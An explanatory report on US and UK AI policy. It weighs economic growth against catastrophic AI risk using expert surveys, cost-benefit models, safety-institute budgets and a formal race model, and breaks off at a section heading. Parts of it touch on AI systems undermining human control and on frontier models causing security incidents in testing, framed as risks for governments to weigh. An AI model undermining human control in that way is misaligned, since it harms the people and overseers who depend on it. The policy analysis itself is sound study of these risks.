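# Economic gain and AI safety in US and UK government policy

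## The two governments, the trade-off and what would count as evidence

Governments want the growth, jobs and industrial strength that artificial intelligence (AI) may bring, and they are also responsible for protecting the public from the harm it may do. Critics of American and British policy argue that when these interests conflict, both governments choose the economic gain and put off dealing with a risk of catastrophe. Judging whether they do so as a rule requires defining some terms and then examining the governments' recorded decisions.

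Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and operate a computer, whereas a narrow one might only read X-rays. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm from AI. People could misuse a model, for instance to design a biological weapon, or they could lose control of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term "loss of control" only for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they could do damage. Of these three conditions, commercial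 pressure most directly affects deployment.

Nobody knows how large the risk is. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts over three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 per cent if governments and firms carried on as before, and at 12 per cent with "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions.

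These figures are averages of what experts believe, as the researchers stress, and the threshold is low, since a purely financial loss of $100 billion qualifies. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for the same date. The drop from 21.5 to 12 per cent matters more here than either level. If the experts are even roughly right, affordable measures would remove a good part of the danger, and a government that declines them forgoes that reduction in risk.

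### Growth now, safety later

In the claimed trade-off, precautions require money and time immediately. Testing delays a product, and a strict rule may send an investor elsewhere. The benefit is preventing a disaster that might have happened years later, perhaps in another country. Bengio and colleagues write that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI capabilities and adopting safety measures that slow development, particularly if they believe others are not adopting comparable measures.

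Britain also faces domestic pressure. The Labour government elected in 2024 set a target of the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich economies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, says this target could lead ministers to prefer lighter rules and accept more risk in exchange, but adds that regulation does not always hinder growth.

Rishi Sunak went further as prime minister and denied that the two aims conflict. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told an audience at the Royal Society that "the future of AI is safe AI" and argued that a reputation for safety would draw jobs and investment to Britain. That may well be true of some measures, such as publicly funded testing that makes customers more willing to buy. It is harder to believe of a rule that keeps a profitable model off the market. Whether there is a trade-off is best judged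 decision by decision.

### Two countries in different positions

Most of the leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are based in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, counts 50 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, compared with 30 from China and one from Britain. The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Stanford HAI puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025.

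The single British entry somewhat understates Britain's role in AI. Google DeepMind, one of the world's main frontier laboratories, has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014 and the index counts its work under Google when ranking organisations. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. However, Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) gives an estimate that Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent. Foreign companies own or run most of the rest of the capacity in Britain, and most frontier models come from abroad.

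The US government can delay the release of most non-Chinese frontier models. The UK government can pass laws for its own market, put conditions on DeepMind, fund testing and try to persuade others. British restraint therefore reduces risk less than American restraint, and the UK gives up less safety when it fails to act.

Britain and the United States have each changed governing party once since frontier AI became a political subject, so we can examine whether a pattern is specific to one party or continues under the other. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, governed from October 2022 until Labour won the July 2024 election under Keir Starmer. Fortune (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, also Labour, succeeded Starmer on 20 July 2026. In the United States, Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president until January 2025, when Donald Trump, a Republican, began a second term.

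### Three kinds of rivalry

"The AI race" is a phrase that covers at least three contests, with different entrants and different prizes.

The race for the technological lead is close and is chiefly between the United States and China. Britain is not a serious contender. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and Anthropic's top model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026.

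Many more countries, including Britain and the United States, compete for investment in offices and data centres, and for the taxes and jobs that come with them. In 2023 Sunak advertised Britain's tax and visa regimes and boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen the country for their European headquarters. Shehadi (2026), in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, describes American firms expanding rapidly in the capital while ministers try to "reduce over-dependency" by encouraging domestic industry.

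Governments also compete for influence over international rules. Sunak wanted Britain to host the first global summit on AI safety and to broker the first international statement on the risks. The American aim is more openly commercial. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the federal institute that tests AI models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

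These contests reward different conduct. In a race for the lead, a country falls behind if it delays. In a competition for investment, it is at a disadvantage if its rules are costlier than a neighbour's, but a pause at a laboratory in California costs the British Treasury very little. Caution can increase a country's influence, because having respected testers gives it something to bring to a negotiation. When a British minister cites the race with China as a reason for light regulation, the argument fits Washington much better than London.

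### Why a government might do little

Suppose that a government is considering a precaution. On a simple cost-benefit view it should go ahead if

s × d × Δp × L > C + R

Here L is the worldwide loss from a catastrophe, and Δp is the amount by which the precaution lowers its probability. The factor d, between 0 and 1, is the weight the government gives to a future loss compared with one today, and s is the share of the loss it counts as its own. The right side contains the direct cost C and the cost R of falling behind a rival who doesn't take the precaution. Inaction can come from a low value of any factor on the left or from a high R, and each of these causes leaves different evidence.

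*Doubt about the risk.* A government may believe that Δp is tiny, because the danger is remote or because the proposed measure would not reduce it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may entrench useless rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed. A government that sincerely doubts the risk refuses even cheap precautions but changes course when the evidence changes, and it has good reason to pay for more evidence in the meantime. Sunak's position in 2023 was similar. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and announced a public institute to study it.

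The government may be *discounting the future*, accepting the danger but giving later losses little weight. If so, we would expect it to act quickly against harms that voters can already see, such as fraud or sexual images of children, and to put off measures against harms that may arrive after the next election. Ordinary financial discounting explains little of this delay. At 4 per cent a year, a loss five years away keeps 82 per cent of its weight, and the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered catastrophes within five years. A politician who cares mainly about the next election discounts later losses far more steeply.

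A government may want to slow down but fear that doing so alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. Researchers have formalised this reasoning in models of races. If this fear drives policy, the government should be willing to accept limits that demonstrably bind the rival too, and to lose sales in order to hold the rival back. A government that warns of a dangerous race while selling its rival the equipment needed to compete does not fit this explanation well.

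*Bearing only part of the harm.* AI is a shared hazard because a danger created by one developer or country falls on all of them. If deaths in a global catastrophe were proportional to population, Britain would suffer a little under 1 per cent of them and the United States about 4 per cent. A precaution worth a dollar to the world would then be worth less than a cent to a British government that counted only its own citizens. Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch within countries. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention. A government in this position would be expected to guard against harms at home and neglect harms abroad. It would neglect them even if it had no rivals, which distinguishes this motive from fear of a competitor.

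Only some of these reasons for inaction amount to putting economic gain first. Sincere doubt about the risk does not count, even if it proves mistaken. Fear of losing a lead to a rival counts if the lead means market share, but not if the feared loss is military. Discounting future harm and indifference to harm abroad both count if the government accepts that the risk is real and doing nothing protects income, investment or jobs. In practice motives are mixed, and doubt can be convenient. A ministry that grows more sceptical after meetings with industry, without new evidence about the technology, deserves less credit for sincerity than one that commissions tests and acts on the results.

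### A test for systematic priority

Systematic priority means repeatedly choosing economic advantage over risk reduction, across governments and decisions, where the two conflict. Much of what governments announce involves no such conflict. Sunak presented the new AI Safety Institute as right both morally and economically. If that was correct, founding it is little evidence of which aim the government would choose if it had to. Cases in which a government could not have both are better evidence, such as a safety bill that investors opposed or a model that officials could hold back only at its maker's expense.

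Each such case should be judged partly by what the government gave up. A small sacrifice is poor evidence of recklessness or caution, whether the government drops a weak rule to secure a large investment or delays a product by a week. The assessment should include cases on both sides, with some allowance for their size, because a list of abandoned safety measures would make almost any government look reckless. If officials block a release on security grounds, that counts against the claim that economic gain always comes first. It does not by itself show concern for the long run, because the officials may have been worried about near-term cyberattacks.

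A tally of visible decisions will understate inaction, because bills that ministers never introduce leave no vote and often no explanation. Promises with deadlines help, because a missed deadline is visible even when the reasons for it are unknown.

Evidence also differs in strength. CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial damage by backing down. Some speeches qualify, such as those in which Sunak promised to found an institute and host a summit, because anyone could check whether he followed through, which they could not do with his promise to "make the right long-term decisions".

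Changes of name are weaker evidence still. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, which could reasonably have been read as a retreat. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its work "won't change". The institute did drop bias, which Sunak had included in its remit in 2023, but it kept chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The American institute is a clearer example. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with CAISI and gave it six tasks, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as the U.S.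 Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI got a longer name. Its six tasks are almost word for word the old ones, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Budgets, laws and blocked releases deserve more weight because somebody has to give something up for them. A finance ministry cannot spend the money for testing on anything else. A law takes up parliamentary time, makes enemies and binds the next government until it has the votes to repeal it. Blocking a release costs a specific company revenue from the first day. But an unenforced law costs industry little, and a government may spend less than it announced.

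## How much reducing AI risk is worth, and what the two governments spend

Whether £66 million a year is a lot to spend on testing AI depends on what the money might prevent. Economists put a price on prevention with the value of a statistical life. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, and American agencies use roughly that figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They infer it mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

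### From the price of a life to a share of GDP

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this price to the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per head. Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent.

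What people would pay to be rid of a risk is not yet a budget, because the money may not remove it. Jones therefore models a choice. A representative person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, which covers anything that makes extinction less likely. At the end of a period, ten years in the main case, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). Otherwise people live out their lives, which are worth V. The person picks x to maximise

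u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings and β is the weight on the future. It pays to go on spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the added chance of survival is worth. Writing s for the share of income that goes to mitigation, Jones turns this condition into

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

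Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Jones assumes a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent. Multiplying the three, 0.01 × 1% × 180, gives 1.8 per cent of GDP.

For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how much spending reduces the risk. In the main case, the risk starts at 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP lowers it to 0.75 per cent, as Jones put it in slides from August 2025. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the dangerous period, and the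 best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. All of these results leave out the value of future generations. Including one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the 15.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent.

### When the best choice is to spend nothing

In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero. Jones's equation for optimal spending shows why:

e^(αx) = α × φ × δ₀ × (value of life)

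Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending works. At zero spending the left side equals 1, so if the right side is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than the benefit it brings. In the main case α is 6.93 and φ is 0.5. The value of life is about 122 rather than 180, because a 40-year-old will have ten fewer years left when the danger arrives and Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. The break-even risk is therefore 1 / (6.93 × 0.5 × 122), or about 0.24 per cent over the decade. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent, Jones's other assumptions imply that it is best to spend nothing.

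The break-even risk should be about ten times higher, however, because the calculation mixes its units. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but measures spending as a share of ten years' income. At the published optimum, paying 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, whereas by Jones's own reckoning removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP. The slides lead to the same conclusion. At $10 million a life, cutting the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 to each American, compared with a year's GDP of about $85,000 a head.

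When the units match, the break-even risk is about 2.4 per cent, and at a risk of 1 per cent the best level of spending in the main case is zero. The other published shares are also too high because of the unit mismatch. The 1.8 per cent in the simple example becomes 0.18 per cent a year for ten years, which is still tens of billions of dollars annually.

There is still a case for spending after the correction, but the right amount depends much more on beliefs about the danger and about whether safety research works. The 8.3 per cent of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5 per cent becomes the right amount for a risk of 5 per cent. Five per cent was the lower of the median estimates in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, although they were not forecasting the risk for a single decade. Of two governments equally concerned about the future, one could spend several per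 cent of GDP because it believed the researchers, and the other nothing because it did not. The same would happen if they agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether safety research works.

Low spending therefore does not prove that a government is impatient, though impatience may be a cause. With a 5 per cent risk and matching units, spending nothing becomes the best choice only if the government discounts the future by at least about 8 per cent a year. That is far above Jones's 1 per cent, but a minister thinking of the next election could discount the future that heavily.

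*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that the danger of extinction makes people care less about the future, since they may not be there to enjoy it. The greater the threat, the less reason they have to invest in anything whose benefits come late, including prevention. Individual mortality has a weaker effect because people can leave children behind. The effect of extinction risk is probably small at the levels in Jones's model, since a 1 per cent chance of extinction lowers the expected value of the future by only 1 per cent. Growiec and Prettner's earlier model, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, supports very large spending on safety even when catastrophe is unlikely.

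### When growth justifies the danger

A government might accept the risk from AI because it expects large benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. In the model, AI raises annual growth from 2 to 10 per cent but carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone.

How much risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If doubling a person's income halves the value of another dollar, a risk of up to about 35 per cent is worth taking. If doubling income cuts that value to a quarter, the limit falls to 4.9 per cent, and if it cuts it to an eighth, to 1.9 per cent. The limit falls because people who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more, but would still lose everything if they died. Even infinite consumption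 would raise the last two limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent.

Better health changes the calculation far more than extra consumption does. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, raising life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, the more cautious two of these three societies should accept risks of 29 and 26.5 per cent. People would be trading one risk of death for another, and the benefit would not shrink as they grew richer. A minister who pressed ahead with AI in order to cure cancer could therefore claim to be protecting lives rather than income.

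The paper treats the size of the danger as fixed, so it does not support pressing ahead without precautions. Jones notes that investment in safety may reduce the danger, and that it may be better to wait for this to happen. Even a society that would accept a 5 per cent risk has good reason to pay to lower it to 2 per cent if the reduction is cheap.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

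Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think reducing the risk is cheap. They ask what the United States should do if it applies the same test to catastrophes as to road safety. Many advocates of work on catastrophic risk appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley consider that a poor guide for an elected government, since it would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation.

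They start from published estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe over the next century, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people: 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Together these give an American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They then list precautions against all three dangers, such as vaccine research, better monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. They expect them all together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

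- With 330 million Americans, each of whom has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens, that reduction saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting by 7 per cent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes comfortably, even though each of these inputs is unfavourable to it. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If the reduction in risk is 0.5 points, which the paper treats as more realistic, and the other inputs are closer to normal practice, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

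Only about $10 billion of the money, or $1 billion a year, is for AI safety and governance. On the paper's cautious assumptions, this part would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe.

Once the units match, the disagreement with Jones's main case is almost entirely about how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. Shulman and Thornley suppose that $400 billion cuts it by a tenth of a percentage point. Jones supposes that a year's American GDP, about $31 trillion, cuts it by a quarter of a point. The first dollars achieve the most in Jones's formula, and measured by those, Shulman and Thornley's programme is more than twenty times as effective. Neither assumption comes from data, but the list of precautions makes Shulman and Thornley's more believable for small sums, because a government can pick the best projects first, whereas nobody has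 a plan for spending a year's GDP on AI safety.

### Doubts about the danger and the remedies

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises several doubts about the estimates of risk in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He points out that deaths from Covid-19 could be counted, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative. Survey answers can be overconfident and can depend on how the questions are worded, and critics of the largest survey object that its approach reflected the standpoint of people already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley concede that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly.

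Jones defends the model's figure of 1 per cent by pointing out that it is well below the survey medians. This is less reassuring once the units are corrected, because 1 per cent is then below the break-even point in the main case. Forecasters in tournaments have also put the chance well below 1 per cent, even for disasters far short of extinction. Shulman and Thornley's argument for the AI part of their programme holds up better, because it requires only a tiny reduction in risk. It would still hold if the danger were a tenth of their estimate, provided that research could remove a reasonable fraction of that smaller risk.

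A harder objection concerns the remedies. Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because the technology is too valuable. Lashkari makes the related point that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so a model that treats safety as a separate purchase leaves out much of the cost. On this view, the true cost of safety is the growth a country gives up, which does not appear in any research budget.

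*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Li Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. If the laboratory takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, the dates of new models do not change. Customers lose about 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during an 18-month period of rapid progress, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if the danger is smaller to begin with. These results are for an assumed scenario, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. They show that a laboratory could reduce the risk without delaying new models, if safety research works about as well as the scenario assumes. Companies and their customers would bear the cost, so a government could require the extra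 safety research by regulation without spending much itself.

Uncertainty about remedies is also a reason to fund research on them. Finding out that a promising method doesn't work saves money later, and discovering an unexpected danger may give people time to act. A model in which a person decides only once how much to spend leaves out both benefits.

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a reply to Jones, questions whether governments value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. It examines what the United States spends to protect the Earth from asteroids. As with AI, preventing the threat benefits the whole world, but the remedy is much better understood, since a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid in 2022. On generous assumptions, the programme cost $3 billion and lowered the ten-year chance of a strike destroying the American population by 12 in a million.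 That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the benchmark Jones uses. The public did not object to the expense, and in a 2023 survey only 9 per cent of adults thought NASA should leave asteroids alone.

Asteroids are a useful comparison because no powerful industry profits from them. The United States spends little on preventing asteroid impacts even though prevention costs no company anything, so the influence of AI firms cannot fully explain small safety budgets. Part of the cause is that voters find it hard to judge whether a government is doing enough about an event that has never happened. Chevalier expects this to be harder still for AI, where the probability is a matter of opinion.

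### What the safety budgets amount to

AISI had £66 million in the financial year 2025/26, and the research plans of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave it £60 million in each of the next four years. Those four years make up the £240 million that ministers announced in 2025. DSIT describes this as enough to "maintain current operations". It was a small cut in cash terms, and inflation would have made it larger. Over the same years, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, was due to rise from £184 million to £400 million.

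The available figure for CAISI's budget comes from the press. An Associated Press story on the website of WSOC-TV (2026) puts it at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. An opinion article in Mint compares the same $10 million with both £240 million and £66 million. The £240 million covers four years, so comparing it directly with CAISI's annual figure makes British spending look more than thirty times as large. It comes to £60 million a year, or $80 million at about $1.33 to the pound, which matches the Associated Press's ratio. Using the previous year's £66 million, the ratio is nearly nine to one.

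The gap is much wider as a share of national income. AISI's £66 million is about 0.002 per cent of a British GDP of some £3 trillion, and CAISI's $10 million is about 0.00003 per cent of American GDP, so Britain's share is between sixty and seventy times as large. Britain spends about a pound per resident on its institute, compared with three cents in the United States. CAISI's annual budget is almost exactly the value of one statistical life, so by the usual federal standard it would be worth the money if it saved one American a year on average.

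The two institutes are only part of public safety research, but adding the rest does not change the comparison much. The US National Science Foundation awarded $20 million in grants for AI safety in 2023, as Shulman and Thornley note. Even if it awarded that much every year, the American total would be $30 million, well under half of AISI's budget. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund for AI security work, open to outside researchers in Britain. AISI runs the fund, so adding it to the institute's budget could count the money twice.

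In October 2026 the British chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI, along with £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the Treasury spreads the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year in total, about thirteen times CAISI's present budget. AI firms including OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new biosecurity laboratory a further £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a 'world first'*.

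The increase came after OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing, which The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as part of the background. A year earlier, ministers had provided for no growth in AISI's work, but they found the money once the danger was easier to see. This could equally mean that the government doubted the risk and then changed its mind, or that it responds to whatever is in the news. Much of the new money is also for cyber defence, where the threat is already present.

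### Public money for growth

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million for AISI came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the AI industry and the use of AI. The £2 billion covers the same four years, 2026-27 to 2029-30 (George Barker, 2025, *Spending Review*). AISI therefore received 12 per cent of the plan's funding. Much of the rest was for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and for a Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British companies and was to receive up to £500 million.

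UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has also committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Some of this may overlap with the £2 billion. Depending on the overlap, the government planned in 2025 to spend between £7 and £17 on developing and using AI for every pound that went to AISI.

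| Public money | Period | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66m | £66m |
| AISI, before the 2026 increase | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £60m |
| CAISI | one year | about $10m | about $10m |
| Rest of the UK's AI action plan | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £1.76bn | £440m |
| UK Research and Innovation, AI funding | 2026 to 2030 | £1.6bn | £400m |
| US asteroid defence | 2025 | about $300m | about $300m |

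A lopsided ratio does not by itself show that the government puts growth first. Computers cost more than testers, and a supercomputer can serve safety researchers too. How the government spends additional money is more informative, and in 2026 the balance shifted towards security. The Treasury itemised £621 million in AI spending in October, of which £415 million went to four security programmes, by the count in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The Sovereign AI Unit got another £140 million.

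The Treasury justified even the security money by its effect on growth. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argues that the economic opportunities will come only if public services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled attacks, and that protection gives investors "confidence to build here". This is a natural argument for a finance ministry, and it may have helped to win the money. But it is strongest for hazards that frighten British investors, such as cyberattacks, and weak for a loss of control over AI that might begin abroad in ten years' time.

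Most of the money for AI growth in the United States is private. Private investment in 2025, as counted by Stanford HAI, was more than 28,000 times CAISI's budget. Companies also fund their own safety research, so public spending understates how much the country spends on safety. Public spending is a better guide to what the federal government can find out without relying on the companies.

### Why free-riding predicts the wrong country

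A country gets only part of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe, and gets it whether or not it has paid, so it has a reason to let others bear the cost. This reason is stronger for a small country. Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would reduce the global risk by 0.1 percentage points, would save about 38,000 British lives on average, compared with 181,500 American ones. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a life are about half as high in Europe as in the United States. Adjusted for this, the benefit to Britain is roughly $68 billion, a little over a tenth of the American $646 billion. The United States should therefore be willing to pay the programme's $400 billion cost alone, but that is far more than Britain should be willing to pay.

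Countries can justify funding more measures if they share the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it costs more than it is worth to the United States alone but less than it is worth to a group of countries together. Without an agreement to share costs, the country with the most to gain can be expected to pay for most of the measures taken, and smaller countries to contribute little.

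The safety institutes show the opposite pattern. The United States has nearly five times as many people to protect and most of the companies to test, yet it spends about an eighth as much as Britain on its institute. Asteroid defence is closer to what the theory predicts, since Chevalier puts European spending per head at about half the American level, and most countries spend a negligible amount. So the American government can pay for a global benefit when it chooses to. Chevalier notes that Congress and the president maintained spending on asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

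Some of Britain's spending may buy benefits that it does not have to share, such as influence abroad and the early knowledge of new models that expert testers give a country with few frontier companies of its own. The United States does not need a well-funded institute for either. These benefits would make AISI worth funding for a medium-sized power even if other countries ignored its findings. They explain why Britain spends something, but not why the United States spends so little.

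Free-riding does not explain how low both budgets are either. Counting only British lives, and using the lower European value of a life, AISI's £66 million would be well spent if each year's work reduced the chance of human extinction by one in four million. The equivalent reduction for CAISI is about one in 340 million. A purely selfish government would spend that much unless it thought the danger was negligible, testing achieved nothing, or the companies would do the work anyway.

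Fear of losing the technological lead explains the shortage of public research money no better, because a larger research budget does not force any company to delay a model. In the cost-benefit condition for a precaution, the term for falling behind a rival is therefore close to zero, and the direct cost is tiny compared with either government's other spending. Because so little economic gain is at stake, the shortage is weak evidence that either government puts that gain first. It is better evidence of disbelief or inattention, and the difference in spending between the two governments suggests that they hold different beliefs about the risk.

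## Why rivals accept more risk than they would choose together

Fear of falling behind a rival matters much more for precautions that slow a developer down than for research budgets, because a rival that skips those precautions may finish first. Economists and philosophers have modelled such races to work out how much risk competitors accept and what would make them accept less. Most of these models describe companies or research teams, so applying them to governments requires further argument.

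### A race in which caution is a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the simplest of these models. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

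A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill counts compared with reducing safety. When µ is small, the teams have similar abilities, and a slight cut in safety can decide the race.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice, they all choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

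- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth 1 − e, with its own, worth 1. The AI works with probability s either way, so the gain is ε × s × e/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous. The loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ / (en)

or complete safety if µ is at least as large as en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 1/2, so the probability of disaster is 1/2. Three teams choose s = 1/3 and the probability rises to 2/3. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the probability is zero.

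An agreement on safety would make all the teams better off. In the race between two bitter rivals, each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would double to 1/2. Without an agreement, they do not choose complete safety, because a team whose rival is completely safe can gain by being slightly less safe.

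### How information can raise the risk

More knowledge makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability x chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. The weakest teams cut safety most. Extra danger costs a team something only if it wins, and a weak team seldom does. To find the overall probability of disaster, one integrates the winner's risk over all the capabilities the winner might have:

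1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

This holds as long as µ is below en − e + 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the only difference in capability that matters is the gap between the top two teams, Δ. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1. At any higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader therefore takes less care when it has a close rival than when it has a long lead.

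The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Risk is lowest when teams know least, because each must then weigh a cut in safety against an average chance of winning. Once teams know more, those that are weak or in a close contest see that they can gain by cutting safety. Risk falls in all three columns if skill counts for more, but Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change how much it counts, which depends mostly on the technology. They see more scope for reducing enmity, through trust and joint projects, and for merging teams.

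### Allies, China and the companies

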